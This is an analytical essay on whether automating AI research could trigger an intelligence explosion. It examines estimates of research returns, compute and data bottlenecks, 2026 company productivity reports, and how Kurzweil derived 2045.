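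Thorstad supports the second option with a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power led to roughly linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. He invites defenders to name a plausible measure that has consistently grown exponentially. The METR time horizon, first published after his paper, is now a candidate because it has grown roughly exponentially.

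The choice of scale affects how fast any such measure appears to grow, as it did with the chess ratings. But feedback depends on how much a higher score speeds up research, which the survey does not measure. If every extra 100 points doubled the speed of research, a linear rise in points would produce exponential growth in that speed.

Another reply doesn't require more intelligent systems. A developer with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of the same system. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines more spending, better chips and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that lasted for a decade, developers could run about ten billion copies for each one they can run today, which is more than the number of people. This would greatly enlarge the research workforce even if no copy became more intelligent, although it would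 not by itself produce AI++.

### The weak version and a model for the strong one

In *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson use two strategies against objections of this kind. The first is to defend the weak version of the hypothesis separately. They argue that it is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong version, and that the objections to it are much less convincing. Thorstad's paper supports them on one point, since he allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

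In his interview with Into AI Safety, Thorstad called the weak version "an entirely different claim" and accused its defenders of backing away from what people had said before. He is right that the claims differ, and evidence for the weak version does not support Chalmers's AI++. But he described the weak version as growth that need not accelerate and need only reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the level of a capable human. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend a stronger claim, that a period of rapid progress will begin once AI systems can contribute to AI research. The abstract of the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly describes the most extreme scenarios as "highly improbable" but a short burst of change that matters for safety as still credible.

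The second strategy is to defend the strong version with a growth model. It includes a number, γ, for how the supply of AI researchers rises with effective computing power. The default value is 1, so that twice the computing power gives twice as many researchers. Adding γ to the earlier equation for software research gives

dA/dt = c(A^γ)^λ × A^(1−β)

where λ again measures how research output rises with labour and β how fast ideas get harder to find. Growth is super-exponential if γλ/β is above 1.

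A commenter on *Rebooting the singularity* questioned the default value, arguing that identical copies of one system lack the varied training and ideas of different researchers. The reply gave the example of Ava, a talented researcher whom a company could duplicate. Her copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones. A company that hired people instead would have to accept less able candidates as it hired more of them. The commenter agreed that a few Avas would be as good as a few new colleagues, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to share all her blind spots.

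The case of many copies matters more, because an explosion would involve thousands or millions of them, but the example offers no evidence about that case. Estimates of λ from human research don't settle the question either, because human researchers differ from one another. If a million copies of Ava contribute less than a million different people would, γλ/β is lower than the default suggests and could be below 1.

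## The economic model of automated AI research

Most of the recent argument about an intelligence explosion turns on the values of λ and β. The equation that contains them comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Applied to AI software, with E for effective research labour, it reads

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

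Modellers usually measure A, the quality of the software, by the computation needed to reach a given performance, so doubling A halves that computation. An AI system that does the work of ten people counts as ten people in E.

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41%, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

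If the number of researchers stays fixed, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β as ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the growth rate never falls. Kremer's equation for ideas has β equal to 0 and λ equal to 1. If β is 1, the growth rate halves with every doubling, and A rises in a straight line.

To keep A growing at a steady percentage rate, the research workforce has to grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. Each doubling of the workforce then produces λ/β doublings of A. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort.

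### When AI systems do the research

Under full automation, better software also means more research labour. Chan and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. If the software makes AI systems cheaper to run, a developer who doubles A can run twice as many of them on the same chips, so E doubles as well. If the software makes systems cheaper to train, the developer gets a more capable system instead of more copies. E then doubles only if the gain in capability is worth twice as many researchers, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. In both cases E = kA, and the equation becomes

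dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ

This is the feedback equation with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ > β, or equivalently when r > 1.

The ratio λ/β, or r, determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how quickly it does. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, r is 2 and each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before. If λ is 2 and β is 1, r is still 2, but each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A forecast therefore requires both exponents, but researchers have much better evidence about their ratio.

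### How economists estimate r

If A and E have both grown exponentially for a long time, the quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of A by the growth rate of E. From 1948 to 2014, American productivity (A) grew by 1.41% a year and research input (E) by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27.

Those figures come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They assumed that λ is 1 and estimated β at about 3.1, which gives an r of 0.32. On that estimate, each time productivity doubles, keeping growth at the same rate takes almost nine times as many researchers.

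However, r can be high even when ideas get harder to find. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold rise in research effort on chips, which is a little over four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times in the same period, so r was about 5. Some of the effort was spending on equipment, so r for labour alone would be lower.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalyzed the productivity data using a version of Jones's equation with random shocks. They estimated r at 0.25, close to the earlier estimate, but could not rule out that λ is zero, in which case the number of researchers would have no effect on productivity. They concluded that believing researchers drove American productivity growth requires reasons from outside this dataset.

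Productivity and research input rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. When two series both grow steadily, many pairs of λ and β fit equally well if their ratio is right. By Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb, the 67 years of data contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three uncorrelated observations would.

Computer chess has better data because developers update the program Stockfish often and test every change. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests a day as the research input and found that λ was 0.39, β was 0.48 and r was 0.83. The standard error on r was 0.15, so the data do not exclude an r of 1. The conditions for estimating r by dividing the growth rates did not hold, and that shortcut would have given 2.4, almost three times as much. The input is also mostly computing, so the result is only indirect evidence of what more researchers would have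 achieved.

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had a single average rate of progress and a count of people who had published in the field. One growth rate cannot determine two exponents and the size of the random shocks, so they used Bayesian estimation, which starts from a wide range of possible values (the prior) and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

| Software | Period | Central r | 90% interval |
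|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The central values are all above 1, but only one of the four intervals lies entirely above 1. The starting range for r was 0.03 to 37.5, so even one observation narrowed it a great deal. That observation could not test whether Jones's equation was the right model.

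In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on such estimates to argue that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Later that year, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r, which Chan and colleagues rely on, range from 1.2 to 1.9.

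The interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold of 1. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) extend below it, so in both fields the evidence is also compatible with progress that slows down after full automation. If the model is right and the counts of researchers are good, r seems more likely to be above 1 than below it, but both conditions are doubtful.

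### Tenfold in seventeen months

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to work out how fast progress could accelerate:

1. Averaged over the three subfields, the central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39.
2. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software alone doubles the efficiency of training.
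4. The growth rate has risen tenfold after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings.
5. Nine doublings, which take 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on, add up to about 17 months.

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

If the series continued forever, it would add up to 19 months. In a hyperbolic model, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the blow-up date, so a tenfold speed-up always arrives when nine-tenths of that time has passed. Chan and colleagues do not expect growth to follow the equation through the last tenth, because r must fall below 1 as software nears its limits. But their result still requires r to stay at its present value while software improves about 360-fold.

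The calculation also covers only software, although Chan and colleagues describe the result as a tenfold rise in the pace of AI progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. On that assumption, if software improved ten times as fast as it does now and computing power stopped growing, AI as a whole would progress about five times as fast.

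### Too many cooks

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the research staff multiplies the speed of progress by 2.6, so each researcher becomes more productive when more people work on the same problem. Economists usually expect the opposite, because researchers may unknowingly pursue the same idea or have to wait for somebody else to finish before they can start. They call this effect "stepping on toes". Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns from it. Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated work and the difficulty of dividing up research among the frictions that could slow an explosion.

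In computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' central estimate of λ is 1.41, with a 90% interval from 0.29 to 6.02. A value above 1 could reflect the advantages of a larger workforce, such as more specialisation, but a simpler explanation is that the estimate depends on the choice of prior as well as the evidence. The prior treats λ and β alike, with a median of 1 for each. When the data point to an r above 1, the method can reach it by raising λ, lowering β or both, and one growth rate is little evidence of which is correct.

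The time until a tenfold speed-up depends on λ − β. The table below shows this time in months for different values of λ. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in every case, and β is set to give the r at the top of each column.

| λ | r = 1.2 | r = 1.39 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72 months | 44 months | 27 months |
| 1 | 37 months | 23 months | 14 months |
| 1.4 | 27 months | 17 months | 11 months |

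The middle column uses Chan and colleagues' value of r. At that value, if researchers get in each other's way enough to bring λ down to 0.5, the speed-up takes more than three and a half years instead of 17 months. That would still be a drastic acceleration, but people would have over two more years to respond to it. An r below 1 would rule out the acceleration, whatever λ is.

### What the estimates measure

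Counting authors is a poor way to measure research labour. Work on language models borrows from other parts of AI, so a count that excludes those fields misses some of the effort. In a new field, a narrow count also tends to grow faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base. Erdil and colleagues estimate that computer vision software doubles in efficiency every nine months and the number of authors doubles about every thirteen, so the simple ratio of software growth to author growth is 1.45. If the right count included slower-growing fields and doubled every eighteen months, the ratio would be 2. If it included only the staff of a few fast-growing companies, the ratio could be below 1.

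Growth in computing power is harder to correct for. Developers had far more computing power every year during the period the estimates cover, and some software improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saves a great deal of computation in large training runs and relatively little in small ones. Crediting the whole saving to researchers would overestimate what they could do with a fixed stock of chips. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the algorithms that most improve capabilities at scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. Both findings suggest that r would be lower in an explosion driven by software alone.

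Another problem is that the estimates of r for AI are based on the efficiency of training, while the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on how efficiently AI systems run once trained. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites older work on how developers can trade computation in training against computation in use, and estimates how capability rises with training efficiency. Together, these imply that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to having two to four times as many copies of the old system. In Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's model, γ would then lie between about 1 and 2, so the usual assumption of 1 would be cautious. This estimate of γ is shaky because it combines studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

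### A second estimate, from company data

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate r using a measure of research effort that combines researchers and computing power for experiments, rather than by counting papers. Staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume effort has tripled each year. The efficiency of training algorithms has also about tripled each year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives an r of 1, which is the threshold.

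The same shortcut overestimated r for chess by a factor of almost three, and the result here is very sensitive to the measure of software progress. The table shows the values of r implied by other estimates of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues list, again assuming that research effort triples each year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
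| Initial training, small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this computing out because they don't know how much of total spending it represents. Including it would raise the estimated growth of effort and lower r.

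They then ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1 and staff and computing power stay fixed, progress accelerates only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so doubling efficiency has raised research effort by only about half.

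Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, though the gain per point has been rising. That conclusion also depends on r. The threshold would be about 11% with an r of 1.39 and about 8% with an r of 1.9, and the estimated gain of 9% already exceeds the lower figure. The comparison is rough because Ho and Whitfill's values count only authors as research input, but it shows that the gap between the 9% gain and the 15% threshold is weak evidence for the conclusion.

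### From thousands of researchers to millions

Economists have tested Jones's equation mainly on economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Full automation would take it far outside that range. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, while Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, with a possible tenfold error in either direction. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that an AI system needs for a day's research.

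Suppose a company's research workforce suddenly grows a thousandfold. With a λ of 1.40 in the equation, progress would be almost 16,000 times as fast, and software that took 4.5 months to double in quality would double in about 12 minutes. With a λ of 0.5, progress would be about 32 times as fast and the doubling would take four days. Nobody could run and evaluate a large experiment in 12 minutes, so a λ of 1.40 cannot hold over an increase that large.

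The tenfold calculation avoids this absurdity by starting from today's pace, as if replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers made no difference at first. This starting point is conservative, but the calculation then uses the equation's exponents while ignoring the effect that the equation implies the larger workforce would have.

A better model would limit how much research can happen in parallel, and the economist Philip Trammell proposed one in 2026. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that historical growth rates are enough to determine whether the loop explodes in the conventional model, but Trammell's model adds a parameter for the limits on parallel research. Past data reveal little about this parameter because no field has ever tried to use a million times its usual number of researchers.

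### Reasons why r could be higher

Some of the errors probably make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only initial training and leave out later training and the tools that developers build around a model, both of which have improved AI systems a great deal. Counting those gains would raise measured progress, and it would also raise r unless the effort behind them had grown just as fast.

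The model may also understate the value of more capable researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. A modeller can account for this by estimating how many extra average researchers would match one slightly better researcher, then repeating the comparison at each higher level of ability. But these ratios are based on differences among people and may not hold for AI systems well beyond human ability.

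Finally, AI researchers might find ways to learn more from small experiments, or work on methods that need fewer experiments. Either would reduce their dependence on computing power, the subject of the next group of objections.

### Experiments that could separate λ from β

Historical data cannot separate the two exponents because the workforce and the software grew together. An experiment can change the workforce while the software stays nearly constant. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and computing power to research teams. If teams with twice the labour made 1.5 times the progress over a few months, λ would be about 0.6. Combined with an estimate of r, this would also give β.

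Such experiments are expensive because a company would have to keep some of its best researchers short of staff or chips. Varying the number of AI agents instead of people would cost less. Companies could spend even less by asking research managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be guesses, but research managers make such choices as part of their job.

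Ho and Whitfill also want tests of how much software progress comes from better training data, and of whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The second test would show how far growth in computing power has inflated r, but it requires some very large runs that few organisations can afford.

Companies could publish other useful figures without running any experiment. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside each company and a breakdown of research spending into staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers. These figures would replace several of the guesses behind an r of 1, but they would still come from workforces close to today's, and returns may be very different for the millionth AI researcher than for the thousandth.

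## Compute, slow tasks and other limits on the feedback loop

The equation behind r has a single input, research labour. AI research also requires computers for experiments, data for training and months for training runs to finish. Adding millions of AI researchers does not by itself give a company more computers or data, or make its training runs finish sooner.

### Many researchers, few computers

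Suppose that a company gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips. The newcomers can design better experiments and stop bad ones early, but they all have to share the same machines. Economists often describe such cases with a constant-elasticity formula. Let L stand for research labour and K for computing, both equal to 1 today and with equal weight:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

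The formula is a kind of average, and ρ determines how much the scarcer input matters. If ρ is 1, it is the ordinary average, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches the square root of K × L, so a hundred times the labour produces ten times the effort. If ρ is below 0, the two inputs are complements, and adding labour alone raises effort only up to a limit.

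Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates the ceiling for ρ = −0.2. If compute, K, stays at 1 and research labor, L, grows without limit, L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero. That leaves ½ to the power −5, which is 32. If progress is proportional to effort, even unlimited superintelligent researchers would improve AI software only about 30 times as fast as today.

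| Increase in labour | Effort if ρ = 0 | Effort if ρ = −0.2 | Effort if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 1,000-fold | 32 times | 10 times | 4.9 times |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000 times | 24 times | 5.6 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 times | 5.7 times |

Davidson sees little difference between the first two columns of results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That is fair for the first tenfold increase, but after a thousandfold increase the shortage of computing power has already cut effort by two-thirds.

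A thirtyfold speed-up would fit a year of progress into 12 days and easily satisfy the weak version of the singularity hypothesis. But it would not last, because near the ceiling more AI researchers add almost nothing, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling anywhere between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI used −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing. Davidson objects that such studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also count workers, and so miss the effect of smarter or faster ones. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He derived this range from his judgement of what abundant researchers could achieve, not from measurement.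 He gives a 10–40% chance that, within a year, better software alone will have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training computation.

A commenter on the post objected that the ceiling depends on where the calculation starts. If a single slow researcher had all of today's chips, the same formula with ρ = −0.4 would imply that no workforce, however large, could go more than a few times as fast as that researcher. The real ceiling therefore depends on whether labour or computing is scarcer today. Computing has grown much faster than the number of researchers, so labour may be scarcer, and adding labour could help more than the table suggests.

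### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the trade-off between computing and labour at AI companies. Their data have 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that if computing can easily replace labour, a company should buy much more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages.

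They estimated the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which computing per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a value below 1 means that labour and computing are complements. They did this in two ways:

- In the first specification, the input is raw computing. Its price fell dramatically relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The elasticity is 2.58, so labour can replace computing and there is no ceiling.
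- In the second, the input is the number of experiments that a company could run at the size of its largest models. The elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Economic theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two results disagree because calculations became cheaper while full-sized experiments became more expensive. Training runs grew so fast that the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies did not replace experiments with staff. Which result applies to an intelligence explosion depends on whether researchers have to test their ideas at close to full size.

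Whitfill and Wu give one reason to prefer the second specification. Adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the result, which should not have happened if the first specification were right. But the second relies on much weaker data. They had a single figure for how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, and assumed that research computing was one-third of training computing at every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of full-sized experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong.

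Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90% of research and development computing and final training runs used 10%. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but nobody has shown that it was.

### Whether better software pays for more experiments

If labour and computing are complements and computing is fixed, software progress accelerates only if β is below 0, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research goes on. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

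Even without a ceiling, a fixed amount of computing power makes the condition harder to meet. If ρ is 0 and labour has half the weight, doubling the workforce raises research effort by only 41%, so r for effort as a whole has to exceed 2. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, from 1.2 to 1.9, would all be too low.

Davidson's main reply is that researchers need experiments, and the same experiment takes half the computing if its algorithm becomes twice as efficient. Doubling A then doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments. In the constant-elasticity formula, doubling both inputs doubles effort whatever the value of ρ, so the threshold returns to an r of 1.

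This works only if experiments can stay the same size. Sceptics answer that better software also makes the leading models more advanced, so useful tests have to grow too. In Whitfill and Wu's second specification, this growth exactly cancels the gain from better software. Davidson points out that the number of full-sized experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs outgrew the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is strong evidence against an elasticity of zero, at which extra researchers could not have made up for the lost experiments, but a milder shortage could still exist. Developers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, but Chan and colleagues think more data is needed to determine how widely this applies.

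Companies can also extend the loop beyond software by buying more chips. In a column for World Commerce Review, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek describe their model of several feedback loops that reinforce one another. Cunningham and colleagues use a version in which the strengths of the loops are added together. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, and the loops in which better AI earns money for chips and data add 0.5, progress accelerates because the total is above 1, although neither part is above 1 alone.

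The money loops are slower, however, because factories and data centres take time to build. The loops also depend on public consent. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Tasks that still need people

Thorstad's bottleneck objection was that one slow step can hold up everything else. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks.

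A simple case shows how the first two interact. Suppose research consists of tasks that must be done one after another, and AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast as people. The whole project then runs 3.6 times as fast. Making the AI a thousand times as fast as people raises the overall speedup only to 5. Keeping it at ten times but letting it do 95% of the work raises the speedup to 6.9. Beyond a certain point, more capable AI helps mainly by taking over tasks that people still do.

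The bottleneck could therefore be temporary. If the share of work that needs people halves every year, the maximum speed-up doubles every year. Chan and colleagues report a related result from Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek's 2026 model, which covers both software and hardware research. If automation advances fast enough in both, an explosion is possible in principle even while some tasks still need people. The result does not show whether automation will advance that fast, and there are no data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

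AI might also speed up only some parts of its own development. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training run that needs two processes, each taking half the computing. If AI eliminates nearly all the computing one process needs, the run needs about half as much as before, and further progress on that process can save almost nothing more. Some improvements also have a low limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such differences to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can work on the slower part.

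### Data and training time

Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have avoided this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from answers that a computer can check. The method suits AI research well because an agent can change a program, run it and measure the result. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

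A shortage of data might therefore produce an uneven explosion, with rapid gains in optimising software and much slower ones elsewhere. Researchers disagree about how serious the shortage would be. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, and another that better algorithms mostly reduce the amount of data a model needs. Filtering bad text out of training data seems to bring a one-time gain, but developers can keep building new practice problems, and AI systems may be able to build them too.

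Training runs are another source of delay, since the largest can take three months or more. If research went ten times as fast as today, AI researchers would make two and a half years' worth of progress at today's pace during one three-month run. The finished model would lack any of those discoveries that have to be in place when training starts. By Ord's theorem, a minimum training time rules out infinite growth. It would also make finite growth less smooth, since developers would have to choose between shorter runs, which produce less capable models, and longer runs, which produce models that are already out of date.

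### What companies and testers measured in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, suggests this may be because AI writes longer programs for the same purpose, and because much of the extra code may be low-stakes work, worth 5–20% as much as normal code, that nobody would have written before. The share of code written by Claude doesn't measure r, which depends on how much faster the software improved as research effort grew.

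The 26% figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) covers research and development as a whole. It is a better guide to how close Anthropic is to full automation, but it too measures a share of work. If Claude took over the easiest quarter first, the rest could take much longer to automate.

OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as research output, but the figure measures effort, and people still set the priorities and judge the results. A wasted agent-workday presumably counts as much as one that leads to a discovery. Estimating r would require data on the growth of total effort over several years and a matching measure of progress.

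Companies also disagree with outside researchers about how much extra labour speeds up progress. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic nevertheless put the overall gain in research and development "well short of" twofold, because research needs computing as well as labour. It estimated that a twofold gain would take a productivity uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. The METR note's guess is that researchers would need to be only about 3.5 times as productive for a twofold gain, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around five times.

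This is a disagreement about how well labour can replace computing. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, if a fivefold increase in labour doubles effort, ρ is about −0.35 and extra labour alone can raise effort at most about sevenfold. If doubling effort takes 40 times the labour, ρ is about −0.96 and the ceiling is barely above 2. Taken literally, Anthropic's estimate would mean that AI researchers could barely more than double the pace of progress without more chips. But the estimate also fits a version of the formula in which labour has only about a fifth of the weight and ρ is 0, and that version has no ceiling.

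In its own tests, Anthropic gives each new Claude model a goal set by people, which is to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

In a more open-ended test, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was based on the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Each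 test covers a single problem, so both are weak evidence about research in general. They also measure what a model can do today, whereas r describes how progress responds to more effort.

Cunningham and colleagues come closest to measuring the feedback itself. They compare a 9% gain per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index with a 15% threshold. The 9% assumes that AI gave engineers no help in February 2025 and had quadrupled their productivity by the time models scored 16 points higher. If the gain in research and development as a whole was less than twofold, as Anthropic says, the same calculation gives less than 4.4% per point. However, these averages can hide a recent rise, and the 15% threshold rests on an untested assumption that r is 1. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the group call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

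### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Compute came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can easily produce many ideas.

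Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new concepts. Still, only two of the 25 people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop in July 2025, records a similar split between people who expected full automation and people who saw AI as one more software tool.

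Both groups could be biased. Company researchers see new systems first, but people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also need to impress investors. Academics told the interviewers that their colleagues reward criticism and might regard talk of an intelligence explosion as cranky. The sample is also small and far from random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

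By the following May, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, as the company researchers would have expected. But Anthropic still reported large gaps in Claude's judgement when choosing goals, so the academics' doubts may be justified.

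## How a growth curve is turned into a calendar date

To get a date from a growth curve, a forecaster has to decide what to plot, how to extend the curve, and which point on it counts as the singularity. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a definite time, so that time is the date. On other curves the forecaster may have to choose a level, and different levels give different dates.

### Kurzweil's 2045

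Kurzweil's curve never reaches infinity, so his best-known date, 2045, depends on a chosen level. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but this plot curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the essay.

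Kurzweil explains the pattern with what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Biological and technological evolution both use the methods from one stage to create the next, so their pace increases exponentially. Any single technology eventually reaches a point where it can't be improved further, but another then replaces it. Integrated circuits were the fifth such technology in computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. The law is a generalisation from past successions, and it doesn't guarantee that a sixth technology will arrive on time.

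*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, gives a reason for the upward curve. Kurzweil assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that more computing produces knowledge faster. If spending on computers stays constant, knowledge grows exponentially. If spending also grows exponentially, knowledge grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially. The extra acceleration therefore comes entirely from the assumption that spending keeps growing.

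For S, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the appendix gives the fitted curve

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

This amounts to one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and 2.5 billion a second in 2000. To get dates from the formula, Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second and that ten billion brains perform 10²⁶. On the curve, $1,000 buys the equivalent of one brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049.

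Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, the year in which he expects new hardware to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. The appendix gives yearly spending on computation as $1 trillion, which would buy that much power once $1,000 of hardware matched all human brains. By the appendix's formula, that happens in about 2049. Reaching the billionfold level by 2045 would take about $41 trillion a year.

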